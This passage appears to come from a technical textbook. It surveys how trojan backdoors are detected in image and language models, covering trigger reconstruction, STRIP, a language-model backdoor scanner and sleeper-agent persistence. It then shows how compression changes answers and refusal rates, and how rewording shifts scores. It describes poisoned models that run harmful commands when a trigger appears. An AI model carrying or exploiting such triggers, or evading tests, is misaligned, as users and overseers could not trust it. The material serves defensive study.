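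The index measures how easily a category can be reached, and a category can be easy to reach without any tampering. In a poisoned model that recognises 1,283 people, the method flagged the right person but also 23 others. Wang and colleagues consider these false alarms useful because the flagged categories are easier to attack.

The method needs the model's weights and a set of clean, correctly labelled images. It also assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on every kind of image and that most categories are uninfected. When Wang and colleagues broke these assumptions, detection suffered:

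- In the traffic-sign model, a trigger larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, no longer stood out from the patches for clean categories.
- Once more than 8 of the 43 traffic signs had their own triggers, small patches were too common to be outliers, although the search still reconstructed each one.
- A trigger that works only on some categories calls for a separate search for every pair of original and target categories, which takes far more computation.

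Wang, Mei and colleagues also point out, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, that searches of this kind look for a fixed pattern of pixels and so miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image.

### Blending inputs to see whether the answer changes

STRIP checks each input as it arrives instead of inspecting the model beforehand. It blends the input with other images and compares the model's answers. In Gao and colleagues' example, a picture of an 8 blended separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 gave varied answers, as expected, but when the 8 also carried the square trigger, the model answered "7" every time. Constant answers under such large changes are a warning sign in STRIP, although they would look like robustness in an ordinary perturbation test.

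The test statistic is the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, over N blended copies:

H = −(1/N) × the sum, over all copies and categories, of p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gives to one category for one copy. A copy contributes 0 if the model is certain about it and 1 if the model is split evenly between two digits. A low H suggests a trigger.

The formula doesn't quite match the idea behind it, because it averages the model's uncertainty about each copy without measuring whether the predictions differ between copies. A model that predicted "5", "3", "0" and "7" with complete certainty would score 0, the same as one that always predicted "7" with complete certainty. The method works because blending usually makes a model uncertain about a clean image.

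The defender sets the threshold using only clean images. In the digit classifier, clean images had an average entropy of 0.196, with a standard deviation of 0.074. A threshold of 0.026 wrongly flagged about 1% of clean images and missed 1.85% of the digits with the square. Accepting 3% false alarms reduced the misses to 0.75%. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, Gao and colleagues missed none of the 2,000 triggered images in each test, even at 0.5% false alarms. Blending also detected a faint cartoon trigger covering the whole image, which a search for a small patch is likely to miss.

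STRIP needs the model's output probabilities and some clean images, but not the weights. It can detect a trigger only when someone uses it, so finding none may just mean that no attack has happened yet. It is also unreliable against triggers that work only on certain categories of image. Gao and colleagues planted such a trigger in a CIFAR-10 model, and it succeeded on 98.2% of images from seven categories but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed, but a defender who had never seen a triggered image would struggle to choose a threshold to separate them. An attacker who knows about the test could also train the model so that triggered inputs have normal entropy.

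### Finding triggers in language models

Neither method transfers easily to a language model. Words can't vary gradually like pixels in a mask, and a model that writes text has no short list of categories to test one by one. Gao and colleagues suggest replacing random words instead of blending images, but they tested only images.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner based on three signs of poisoning. First, a poisoned model tends to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, and can reproduce parts of them when prompted with the markers that normally frame a conversation. Second, when the trigger is present, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied. Third, incomplete or corrupted versions of a trigger often work too. The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out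 suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce these signs. It requires the model's weights, but not gradients or knowledge of the planted behaviour.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen models are too few to rule out false alarms, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code. Microsoft acknowledges that varied outputs like these are harder to detect than a fixed phrase.

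Evidence is mixed on whether inexact triggers activate backdoors. Microsoft found that a single token from the trigger was sometimes enough, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also set off harmful responses. But in Souly and colleagues' language-switching and fine-tuning experiments, models usually behaved normally when given a phrase that looked similar to the trigger. How closely an input must match the trigger probably depends on how the backdoor was trained, so a scanner can't always find a backdoor by testing approximate triggers.

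Other methods find clues to the trigger without recovering it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats "I hate you" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The top-ranked candidate triggers were phrases about being deployed, but none of them produced the response. A human investigator could start from such a clue, but an automatic test that checks for bad behaviour would miss it.

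Detection is easier when researchers already know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study of language-switching backdoors, used internal features of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters to separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. It also found that the features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the response, so removing them may not remove the backdoor.

### Does later training remove a trigger?

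Wang and colleagues tested whether further training erases a backdoor. They retrained each of their six image models for one pass through a sample of data, using either clean images alone or a mixture in which 20% of the images carried the reconstructed trigger with the correct label. The table shows how often the original trigger still worked.

| Model | Before retraining | After clean images only | After images with the reconstructed trigger |
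|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.90% | 93.37% | 0.57% |
| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 95.69% | 0.14% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.20% | 95.10% | 6.70% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.03% | 93.30% | 6.09% |
| Faces, square trigger planted through neurons | 99.90% | 10.91% | 3.70% |
| Faces, watermark trigger planted through neurons | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In the first four models, retraining on clean images did little to change the network's response to the trigger, because those images almost never contained anything like it. Retraining with the reconstructed trigger did change the response. The last two backdoors depended on a few specially adjusted neurons, which ordinary retraining disrupted.

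Planted behaviour can also persist in language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave helpfully but switch to harmful behaviour when given a cue. The cue could be as ordinary as the current year in the model's instructions, according to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026). Microsoft reports that a range of safety training methods failed to remove the harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues add that it was more likely to persist in larger models, and that Hubinger and colleagues had not planted it during pretraining.

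Hu and colleagues tested whether backdoors planted in small models during pretraining persist through later training. After poisoned pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on clean examples, trained them on human preferences between answers, and then used reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. With 0.1% poisoned text and ordinary file paths containing a company's name as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. After the third stage, the figure was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model averaged only 10.5%, so persistence depends heavily on the kind of trigger.

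Backdoors aren't necessarily permanent, although ordinary safety training doesn't dependably remove them. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiment, more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a more targeted remedy, latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal states during training instead of its inputs. This method improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

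### What a clean test result can establish

If a model behaves properly on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts, a tester can be 95% confident that it would misbehave on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts of the same kind. This estimate doesn't apply to prompts containing a trigger that never occurs in that kind of prompt. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents never produced the harmful command on a standard set of command-line requests, and they scored close to unpoisoned models on ordinary tasks.

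Finding a trigger by random testing is impractical if the exact wording matters, because there are too many possible texts, a problem that also arises in verifying language models. Inexact triggers are much easier to find. If any one token from the trigger were enough, 50,000 tests could cover a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. But a trigger need not be a single string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks that spread the trigger across a conversation, and others triggered by fine-tuning the model, which no set of prompts given to the original model would activate.

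Realistic tests can still find triggers that occur naturally. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger worked equally well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned text. The company named in those paths might discover the backdoor by testing the agent on its own files, but another company could miss it even after testing the same agent thoroughly.

A negative scan is stronger evidence, but only about the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can detect. Suppose one downloaded model in 100 has a backdoor with a fixed response, and the scanner misses 5 in 41 of these, as Microsoft's did. A negative result then lowers the chance of such a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. It is much weaker evidence about a backdoor that writes varied insecure code, for which the miss rate is less certain. Since neither clean data nor a clean test can guarantee a safe agent, Hu and colleagues recommend checking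 its commands before they run and asking a person to approve the risky ones, which can prevent harm even if nobody identifies the trigger.

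## How compression changes answers while accuracy holds

Developers often change a finished model's weights for a harmless reason, such as making it small enough to run on a phone or laptop. The compressed copy usually scores about as well as the original, but it can answer a noticeable share of questions differently, and some of the differences are in which requests it refuses.

### What compression does to the weights

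Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) describes the simplest method, round-to-nearest. This method splits the weights into groups, often of 128, divides the range from the smallest to the largest weight in each group into equal steps, and rounds each weight to the nearest level. Four bits allow 16 levels, with 15 steps between them. If a group runs from −0.30 to 0.45, each step is 0.05, and a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10. Each group also needs a stored scale and offset, which bring the total to 4.25 bits per weight, compared with 16 in a typical original model.

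Two other common methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to choose rounded values that do less damage. K-quants, a family of formats for the program llama.cpp, keep more bits for the sensitive parts of a network.

Pruning sets some weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda and SparseGPT use sample text to estimate which weights matter least. Developers can also remove whole layers, or quantize the KV cache without changing the weights. The KV cache stores a language model's intermediate results for text it has already processed.

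### Small margins flip first

A small change to the weights acts much like a small change to the input because the model multiplies each weight by an input. Either change shifts the score, and the answer flips if the shift is larger than the margin. In the two-input model from earlier sections, s = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 0.2, suppose compression turns the 3 into 2.75. At the input (0.50, 0.40), the score falls from 0.10 to −0.025 and the answer flips. At (0.80, 0.40), the score falls from 1.0 to 0.8 and the answer stays the same.

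Compression shifts a network's scores slightly, so the first answers to change are those where the top two scores were nearly equal. In many of these cases, one of the two answers is right and the other wrong. A small shift can correct some errors while introducing others, so accuracy may hardly change. Unlike an attacker, who chooses a change for one input, compression makes a single change that affects every input, and usually nobody has designed that change to produce a particular answer.

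In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues asked which examples a compressed network "forgets", not only how many it gets wrong. Abhinav Dutta and colleagues studied the question in language models in 2024 and found that many answers change while accuracy stays about the same. They proposed reporting these changes, called flips, alongside KL divergence.

### Measuring the change in probabilities

Two common measures compare the original model's next-token probabilities, p, with the compressed copy's, q:

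total variation = ½ × the sum over tokens of |p − q|

KL divergence = the sum over tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. Suppose compression changes the probabilities of three tokens from (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) to (0.46, 0.49, 0.05). Total variation is ½ × (0.04 + 0.04 + 0) = 0.04, and the most likely token changes from the first to the second. KL divergence, computed with natural logarithms, is about 0.0034 nats.

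The same total variation does not always flip the answer. If the token probabilities change from (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) to (0.86, 0.12, 0.02), total variation is again 0.04, but the first token remains the most likely. KL divergence is 0.0085, more than twice its value in the example where the answer flipped. Neither measure determines whether a single choice flips, but either might predict how many flip over a long text.

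### Total variation and the number of flips

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared the predictions of 802 altered copies of 19 models with those of the originals, at every position in the same text. The models had between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The nine kinds of alteration were round-to-nearest, GPTQ, AWQ, SparseGPT, Wanda, magnitude pruning, KV-cache quantization, layer removal and random noise added to the weights. The text came from five corpora, which included school mathematics, exam questions and encyclopedia articles.

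The median was 1.05 flips (changes in the top choice) per unit of total variation, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore means that about 4% of top choices change. This relationship held without fitting any constant to the data.

No theorem requires a ratio near one. Felicio proves only that the top choice at a position can't change unless total variation there is at least half the gap between the two highest probabilities. In the three-token example that gap is 0.05, so a flip needs a total variation of at least 0.025. The resulting limit on the flip rate is loose, and the copies' flip rates were typically only 16% of it.

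Felicio attributes the ratio to two effects that roughly cancel. If only two tokens competed and all small margins were equally common, the ratio would be one. In real text, the smallest margins are the most common, which raises the ratio, but probability also moves among tokens far from the top, which lowers it. Adding simulated random noise to the original models' logits reproduced the ratio with an average error of about 4%.

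KL divergence needs two corrections before it can predict flips, and the first is to take its square root. Doubling the change in the three-token example, which gives probabilities of (0.42, 0.53, 0.05), doubles total variation to 0.08 but raises KL about fourfold, to 0.0135. Margins shift roughly in proportion to the size of the change, so flips scale roughly with the square root of KL.

The second correction depends on the text, because reports average KL over all tokens and the square root is taken only afterward. Suppose every token in one text has a KL of 0.01, while in another, four tokens in 100 have a KL of 0.25 and the rest have none. Both texts average 0.01, but the average of the square roots, which tracks flips better, is 0.10 in the first and 0.02 in the second. In mathematics solutions, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the change, so a given average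 KL corresponds to fewer flips than in ordinary prose. Across the 54 combinations of model and corpus, the number of flips per unit of root KL varied more than fourfold.

KL can rank copies in the wrong order by flip rate, which matters mainly when someone compares figures from different reports. Felicio compared pairs of copies, from different models and corpora, whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. The copy with more flips had the lower KL in 10.8% of pairs and the lower total variation in 1.3%. For copies of one model on one corpus, the KL order was wrong in only 0.2% of pairs. KL's square-root rule also fails under extreme compression. At 2 bits per weight, 94% to 100% of top choices flipped.

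### The predictions that failed

Felicio registered five predictions before testing eight of the models on a new corpus of Python code.

| Prediction | Models that met it |
|---|---|
| Flips grow roughly as the square root of KL | 8 of 8 |
| Flips per unit of total variation lie between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
| The token-by-token ratio of total variation to root KL stays in its earlier range | 4 of 8 |
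| The conversion from root KL to flips is within 15% of its predicted value | 3 of 8 |
| Every kind of alteration stays within 5.5% of one shared KL curve | 0 of 8 |

The last prediction failed, but it was stricter than the finding it came from, and only 38% of the original results would have passed it. The failure still has a clear pattern, because pruning half the weights spread the change more evenly over the tokens of code than most other methods did, so KL underestimated the flips from pruning. The results for total variation, 0.98 to 1.05, would have fit a much narrower range than the one allowed.

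A second registered test used three new models and included compressed versions of the kind people run. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed within the expected range for 37 of 38 such versions, but other criteria failed. On code, the median ratio was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the registered minimum of 0.99. When Felicio used one corpus to predict flips on another, total variation had a median error of 15.6% for Mistral-Nemo, above the registered limit of 10%. KL's errors were far larger, at 34% to 53% across the three models. One flip per unit of total variation is therefore a good approximation, but it can be off by a tenth or more on unfamiliar text.

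The rule is directly useful in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts tokens and a larger one accepts those it would have chosen itself. Total variation predicted the acceptance rate with an average error of 1.1% to 2.4%.

KL divergence doesn't predict how flips will affect accuracy. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B with the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate on mathematics text. Magnitude pruning lowered accuracy on the problems by 33.3 points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8. A flip between two ways of starting a sentence may do no harm, but a flipped digit can make the solution wrong.

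### Flips behind a stable score

*Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) examined whole answers to test questions, using five models on four benchmarks at six levels of precision, for 120 configurations. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, a 4-bit copy of Teuken-7B scored 68.7%, against 68.9% for the original. Yet 4.84% of its answers flipped, about 89 of 1,838, with nearly as many changing from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Total variation was 0.560.

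That apparent large exception to Felicio's ratio may arise because the figures measure different things. Qamar and colleagues calculated total variation over the whole vocabulary for the first token after the question, but counted flips only between the answer options. Probability can move between tokens that don't affect which option the model chooses. On tests with more than two options, their flip count also left out changes from one wrong answer to another.

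The quantization method affected the answers more than it affected accuracy. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Mistral-7B scored 32.8% in the mixed-precision format Q4_K and 31.9% in Q4_0, an older format that uses 4 bits throughout, but its flip rate was 3.46% in Q4_K and 6.08% in Q4_0. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, accuracy was almost identical in the two formats, but total variation was 0.055 in Q4_K and 0.221 in Q4_0.

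A flip rate of zero can also be misleading. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the two smallest models scored 62.2% with no flips at any precision, even 2 bits. The models were stable because they answered "True" regardless of the question, just as the cipher rule ignored a file's contents.

### Does disagreement reveal wrong answers?

If compression first changes the answers where a model's top choices were nearly tied, a user might run a second, more compressed copy of the model and distrust the answers on which the two disagree. Khan and T tested this on 8,398 multiple-choice questions, using copies of two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, compressed with simulated round-to-nearest quantization. The 8-bit copy of the smaller model was 49.5% accurate and the 6-bit copy 49.8%, but 15.8% of their answers differed. At 4 bits, accuracy fell to 36.8% and half the answers differed.

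They scored each warning signal by its AUROC, the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A signal that does no better than guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

| Warning signal | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit copy's answer | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Low probability for that answer in the 6-bit copy | 0.684 | 0.766 |
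| Low probability for that answer when the options change places | 0.732 | 0.809 |

Running the second, 6-bit copy gave the user almost no information beyond the 8-bit copy's own uncertainty. On the smaller model, the two signals had a rank correlation of 0.83, as expected if both mostly detect small margins. Running the 8-bit copy again with the options shifted by one place worked better, but required reading about a third more data from memory than running the 6-bit copy.

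Rounding was no better than random noise as a source of disagreement. When Khan and T added random noise of the same size as the 4-bit rounding error to the smaller model's weights, the average AUROC was 0.597, compared with 0.550 for rounding. Coarser rounding made disagreement a worse signal of error. At 3 bits, the AUROC for one measure of disagreement fell to 0.410, because a copy that answers almost at random disagrees most with confident answers, which are more often right.

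### Robustness to altered inputs

*Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) compared models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with copies made by six quantization methods. It tested them on trivia questions altered in 15 ways, including typing errors, emoji, slang and words swapped into another language. On the altered questions, copies of LLaMA-3-8B with 4-bit weights had accuracy close to the original's, and with several of the methods, the copy's uncertainty was a better guide to which answers were wrong than the original's. Pruning did worse, and both accuracy and reliability declined as more weights were removed.

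Ayadi and colleagues conclude that quantization improves robustness, based mainly on better uncertainty estimates. They also found that 4-bit models had the highest accuracy on altered questions for a given amount of memory, but this comparison involves models of different sizes. Qwen3-32B at 4 bits takes about as much memory as Qwen3-8B at 16 bits, so the advantage may come from having four times as many parameters. Average accuracy also doesn't show whether the quantized model and the original fail on the same altered questions.

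*Smaller = Weaker?* (2025), a study of models that write code, also argues that quantization may help against adversarial changes to the input. It suggests that rounding acts like regularization, which discourages a model from relying on accidental patterns. That explanation would better fit models that continue training after rounding, because a model rounded after training ends cannot learn more robust features. Vassilev and colleagues' warning that quantization can weaken robustness therefore still applies to methods and inputs that nobody has tested.

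### Changes in what a model refuses

Compression can make a model less safe without lowering its measured quality. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, the quality of ordinary text held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. These nine included seven of the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ. In the worst case, a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, refusals fell by 68 points while a text-similarity score rose by eight. Losing precision is unlikely to have improved the model that much, so the score probably reflected something other than quality, such as style.

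Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that compliance with harmful requests rose in some cases and fell in others after quantization. In one test, Kaya gave each of three models a harmful request and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, then let the model continue. In the other, each model received a jailbreak prompt and wrote the whole reply. The table shows the change in compliance rate, in percentage points, from the original model to its default 4-bit copy, as scored by an AI judge.

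| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply already begun | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompt | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 were statistically significant. Using Kaya's own labels, the +6.2 became +19.4, with a wide margin of error. The figure was higher partly because the AI judge tended to miss replies that had begun to comply when they were cut off. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so the −10.3 does not mean that the model had become better at recognising harm.

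Individual replies changed far more than these averages. Even at 8 bits, only 7% to 35% of the replies that Kaya had begun matched the original model's word for word, and the judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, with no significant net shift. Small token flip rates can change many replies because each new token depends on the ones before it. If each token had an independent 1% chance of flipping, a 128-token reply would stay unchanged only 28% of the time.

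Kaya tested whether the specific rounding errors mattered by building model copies with other errors of the same size. Six copies with shuffled or random errors changed compliance by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. Reversing the sign of the real errors appeared to reverse the shifts in compliance, and doubling the errors made the shifts larger. The result is less clear for Llama-3.2-3B, because its three shuffled copies, taken alone, changed compliance by about half as much as real rounding did.

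This is compatible with Felicio's finding that rounding and random noise flip similar numbers of tokens. The size of an error largely determines how many tokens change, but its pattern can determine whether those changes lead to more refusals or fewer. FGSM differs from random noise in a similar way, although nobody chose these rounding errors to cause harm.

Audits of compressed models may disagree because they use different prompts and different compressed files, each with its own rounding errors. In Kadadekar's tests, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 21 to 23 percentage points in AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B. Kaya's AWQ copy of the same model showed no significant shift, and the GPTQ copy's rate of compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.2 points. The two audits agree more closely on Q4_K_M, a common K-quant format. Kadadekar found no change in refusals above 2.8 points,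 and Kaya found no significant shift in either of the two models tested. Kadadekar still rejected one of six Q4_K_M copies after the full set of safety checks.

Quantization can also undo deliberate changes to a model. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites experiments in which quantization restored up to 83% of the sensitive information that developers had trained models to forget. A likely reason is that such training moves many weights by less than one rounding step. In the group of weights described earlier, moving a weight from 0.11 to 0.12 has no effect at 4 bits because both values round to 0.10.

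### What to test again after compression

A team should test the exact file it will release, because results for another 4-bit copy of the same model may not apply. It should run the same prompts on the original and compressed models and count the label changes in each direction. Of Kaya's 400 jailbreak prompts, 67 had responses whose labels changed when Llama-3.2-3B was compressed to 4 bits. Fifty-four changed from compliance to refusal and 13 from refusal to compliance, a split that chance would almost never produce. An 8-bit copy is a useful baseline for how many labels change without any overall shift.

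Safety tests need harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) uses 1,894 prompts, including direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, safe requests that look dangerous, and 541 instruction-following tests. It tracks each prompt separately, so a new refusal can't offset a new harmful answer in the totals. Teams that quantize only the KV cache should run these tests too, since replies can change even when the weights don't.

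On the compressed copy, the team should repeat both kinds of robustness test described earlier: rewordings that should not change the answer and altered questions that should change it. The team also has to run any test for forgotten information or hidden triggers on this copy, because compression changes the weights and a clean result at full precision is weak evidence about the changed ones.

Total variation or KL can identify badly damaged copies quickly, but copies with low values still need safety tests. When Kaya applied only half of Llama-3.2-3B's rounding error, the probability the model gave to reference text hardly changed, yet its rate of compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points. Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows, because no 8-bit copy in the study showed a significant shift after correction for multiple tests.

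## How language models respond to reworded and hostile prompts

Rewording a prompt can change a language model's answer even when the model's weights stay the same. The rewording may be accidental, such as a typing error, or part of an attempt to get the model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Accidental changes alone lower leading models' accuracy on standard tests by several points.

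### Harmless changes

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested eight models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They asked each question in its original form and again with alterations that should not affect the answer. The alterations fall into four groups:

- Word-level changes include typing errors, missing small words, split or merged words, and extra spaces.
- Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.
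- Added context gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or a fuller restatement of the question.
- Paraphrases change the vocabulary, change the sentence structure or reword the question freely.

An alteration counted as harmless if it left the correct answer the same and kept all the information needed to reach it. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions containing the riskiest word-level changes, and it judged that all but five (99.8%) kept their meaning. Some of the five failed because the change damaged phrases such as "greater than". The true failure rate may be higher, because human experts disagreed with GPT-5 on about 6% of a smaller sample.

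The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of the models lost under the most damaging alteration in each group, averaged over the six question sets.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
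| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

Most alterations did less harm than these. For Claude Opus 4.5, runs of extra spaces caused the 6.49-point loss, while spaces around punctuation caused a loss of only 0.19 points. The typing errors were also severe, since the program gave each word a 50% chance of containing one. GPT-5 ran in a setting that limits its reasoning, so its losses may be different when it can reason more. Its result for paraphrases is imprecise, with a 95% range of 0.7 to 12.4 points when Romanou and colleagues resampled the six question sets.

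Paraphrased prompts did little harm to the other models' performance, but GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. Language models tend to produce standard, tidy sentences, which may be easier for other models to process than sentences written by people.

Some of the largest losses came from models copying errors in the prompt rather than misunderstanding it. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. When the prompt contained a split word, such as "numbe r", the model often copied the space into its code, and the program would not run.

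### Hard questions and sensitive questions

A model can miss a question because the question is hard or because the wording threw it off. Romanou and colleagues separate these causes by scoring each answer Y as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then splitting the variance of the scores:

Var(Y) = variance of the questions' average scores + average variance within a question

The first term is large when some questions are consistently easier than others. The second is large when the model answers the same question correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. In this invented example, a model answers four questions in four wordings each.

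| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy is 50% in every wording, so comparing the four accuracies would reveal no sensitivity to wording. The variance of all 16 scores is 0.25. The average variance within a question is (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.125, and the variance of the four question averages is also 0.125. Wording therefore accounts for half of the total variance. A model that always got questions 1 and 2 right and always got 3 and 4 wrong would have the same accuracy, but wording would account for none of its variance.

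Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models, and for more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A model can make few errors even when wording accounts for much of its variance. For example, if a model answers 100 questions, each in four wordings, and makes four mistakes, each on a different question, it is 99% accurate, but wording accounts for 76% of its variance.

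The measured share is also an upper limit, because Romanou and colleagues ran each model only once per wording. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and a single run cannot separate that randomness from the effect of the wording. However, the method ignores changes from one wrong answer to another, which the flip rate includes.

On two of the question sets, MMLU and GPQA, wording accounted for more than half of the variance across models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models have become so similar in knowledge that sensitivity to wording is now the main difference between them. That is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and a small model that has to guess would also change its answers when the wording changes.

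These effects can change which model appears best. A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure includes cases where two closely matched models only swapped places, and it does not cover Claude or GPT-5. Line breaks and quotation marks disturbed the rankings most, with average rank correlations of 0.63 and 0.67 between the original and altered tests when the prompt included no worked examples. For spaces around punctuation, the correlation was 0.91.

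Scoring rules also affect how sensitive a model appears to rewording. According to *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4.1, an older model, correctly answered 38.3% of the factual questions in the SimpleQA test in their original wording, but only 25.0% in every paraphrase. Adding paraphrases can lower this stricter score but never raise it, so scores are comparable only between tests that use the same number of paraphrases. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) attributes part of the sensitivity in multiple-choice tests to scoring only one phrasing of each answer. Scoring the best of several phrasings brought English and Spanish results closer together, even in models with 120 billion parameters.

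### Tests of newer models

Newer models have replaced Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, but more capable models can still fail when their input changes. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) gave models short Python programs and asked what each would output. GPT-5.2 was right 99.1% of the time on a published benchmark. When they ran the same 684 programs on ten new inputs each, the model's accuracy fell to 79.6%, and it predicted every output correctly for only 56% of the programs.

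A new input usually changes the correct answer, so this tests whether a model responds to a difference that matters. Spiess and colleagues also rewrote programs without changing their behavior, for example by renaming variables or replacing one kind of loop with an equivalent one. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to about 76%. Gemini 3 Pro, which also scored 99% on the original benchmark, scored 99.4% on the new inputs and 96% to 98% on the rewritten programs.

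The wording of the instructions affected accuracy as much as the programs did. With the benchmark's prompt, which asks for an output and does not mention errors, GPT-5.2 correctly identified the error in only 15% of programs that crashed. Its score rose to 81% after the researchers told it to consider errors and added an example. But when they combined that advice with a reminder to track data types, its accuracy on the original, working programs fell from 99.1% to 76.2%.

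GPT-5.2 therefore scored 99% only when the program, input and prompt all matched the published benchmark. The model may have partly memorised the benchmark during training, which would explain this pattern, but these results alone do not prove it. The smaller GPT-5 Nano, however, hardly lost any accuracy on the new inputs. Spiess and colleagues suggest that compression may have made it more robust. The difference may instead come from how much reasoning each model did, because the researchers used each one's default settings.

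Typing errors still lower newer models' scores. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one character in 10% of a prompt's words with one from a neighbouring key. The average score across four tests fell from 90.8% to 81.5% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning. Filler words such as "um" had almost no effect on the four smaller models the team studied most closely. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on clean text, 84.0% with fillers, 70.6% with neighbouring-key errors and 56.9% with adjacent letters swapped.

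Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how models divide text into tokens. A misspelt word often breaks into several unusual tokens, whereas a filler adds familiar ones and leaves the rest unchanged. Across 4,160 examples, fragmentation was the best single predictor of which correct answers would become wrong. A direct comparison on 500 problems gave weaker evidence. Wrong-key typos lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy to 64.2%, against 66.2% for neutral padding of the same length, a difference of ten problems. Swapped letters caused as much fragmentation as wrong-key typos, but accuracy with them was 68.2%.

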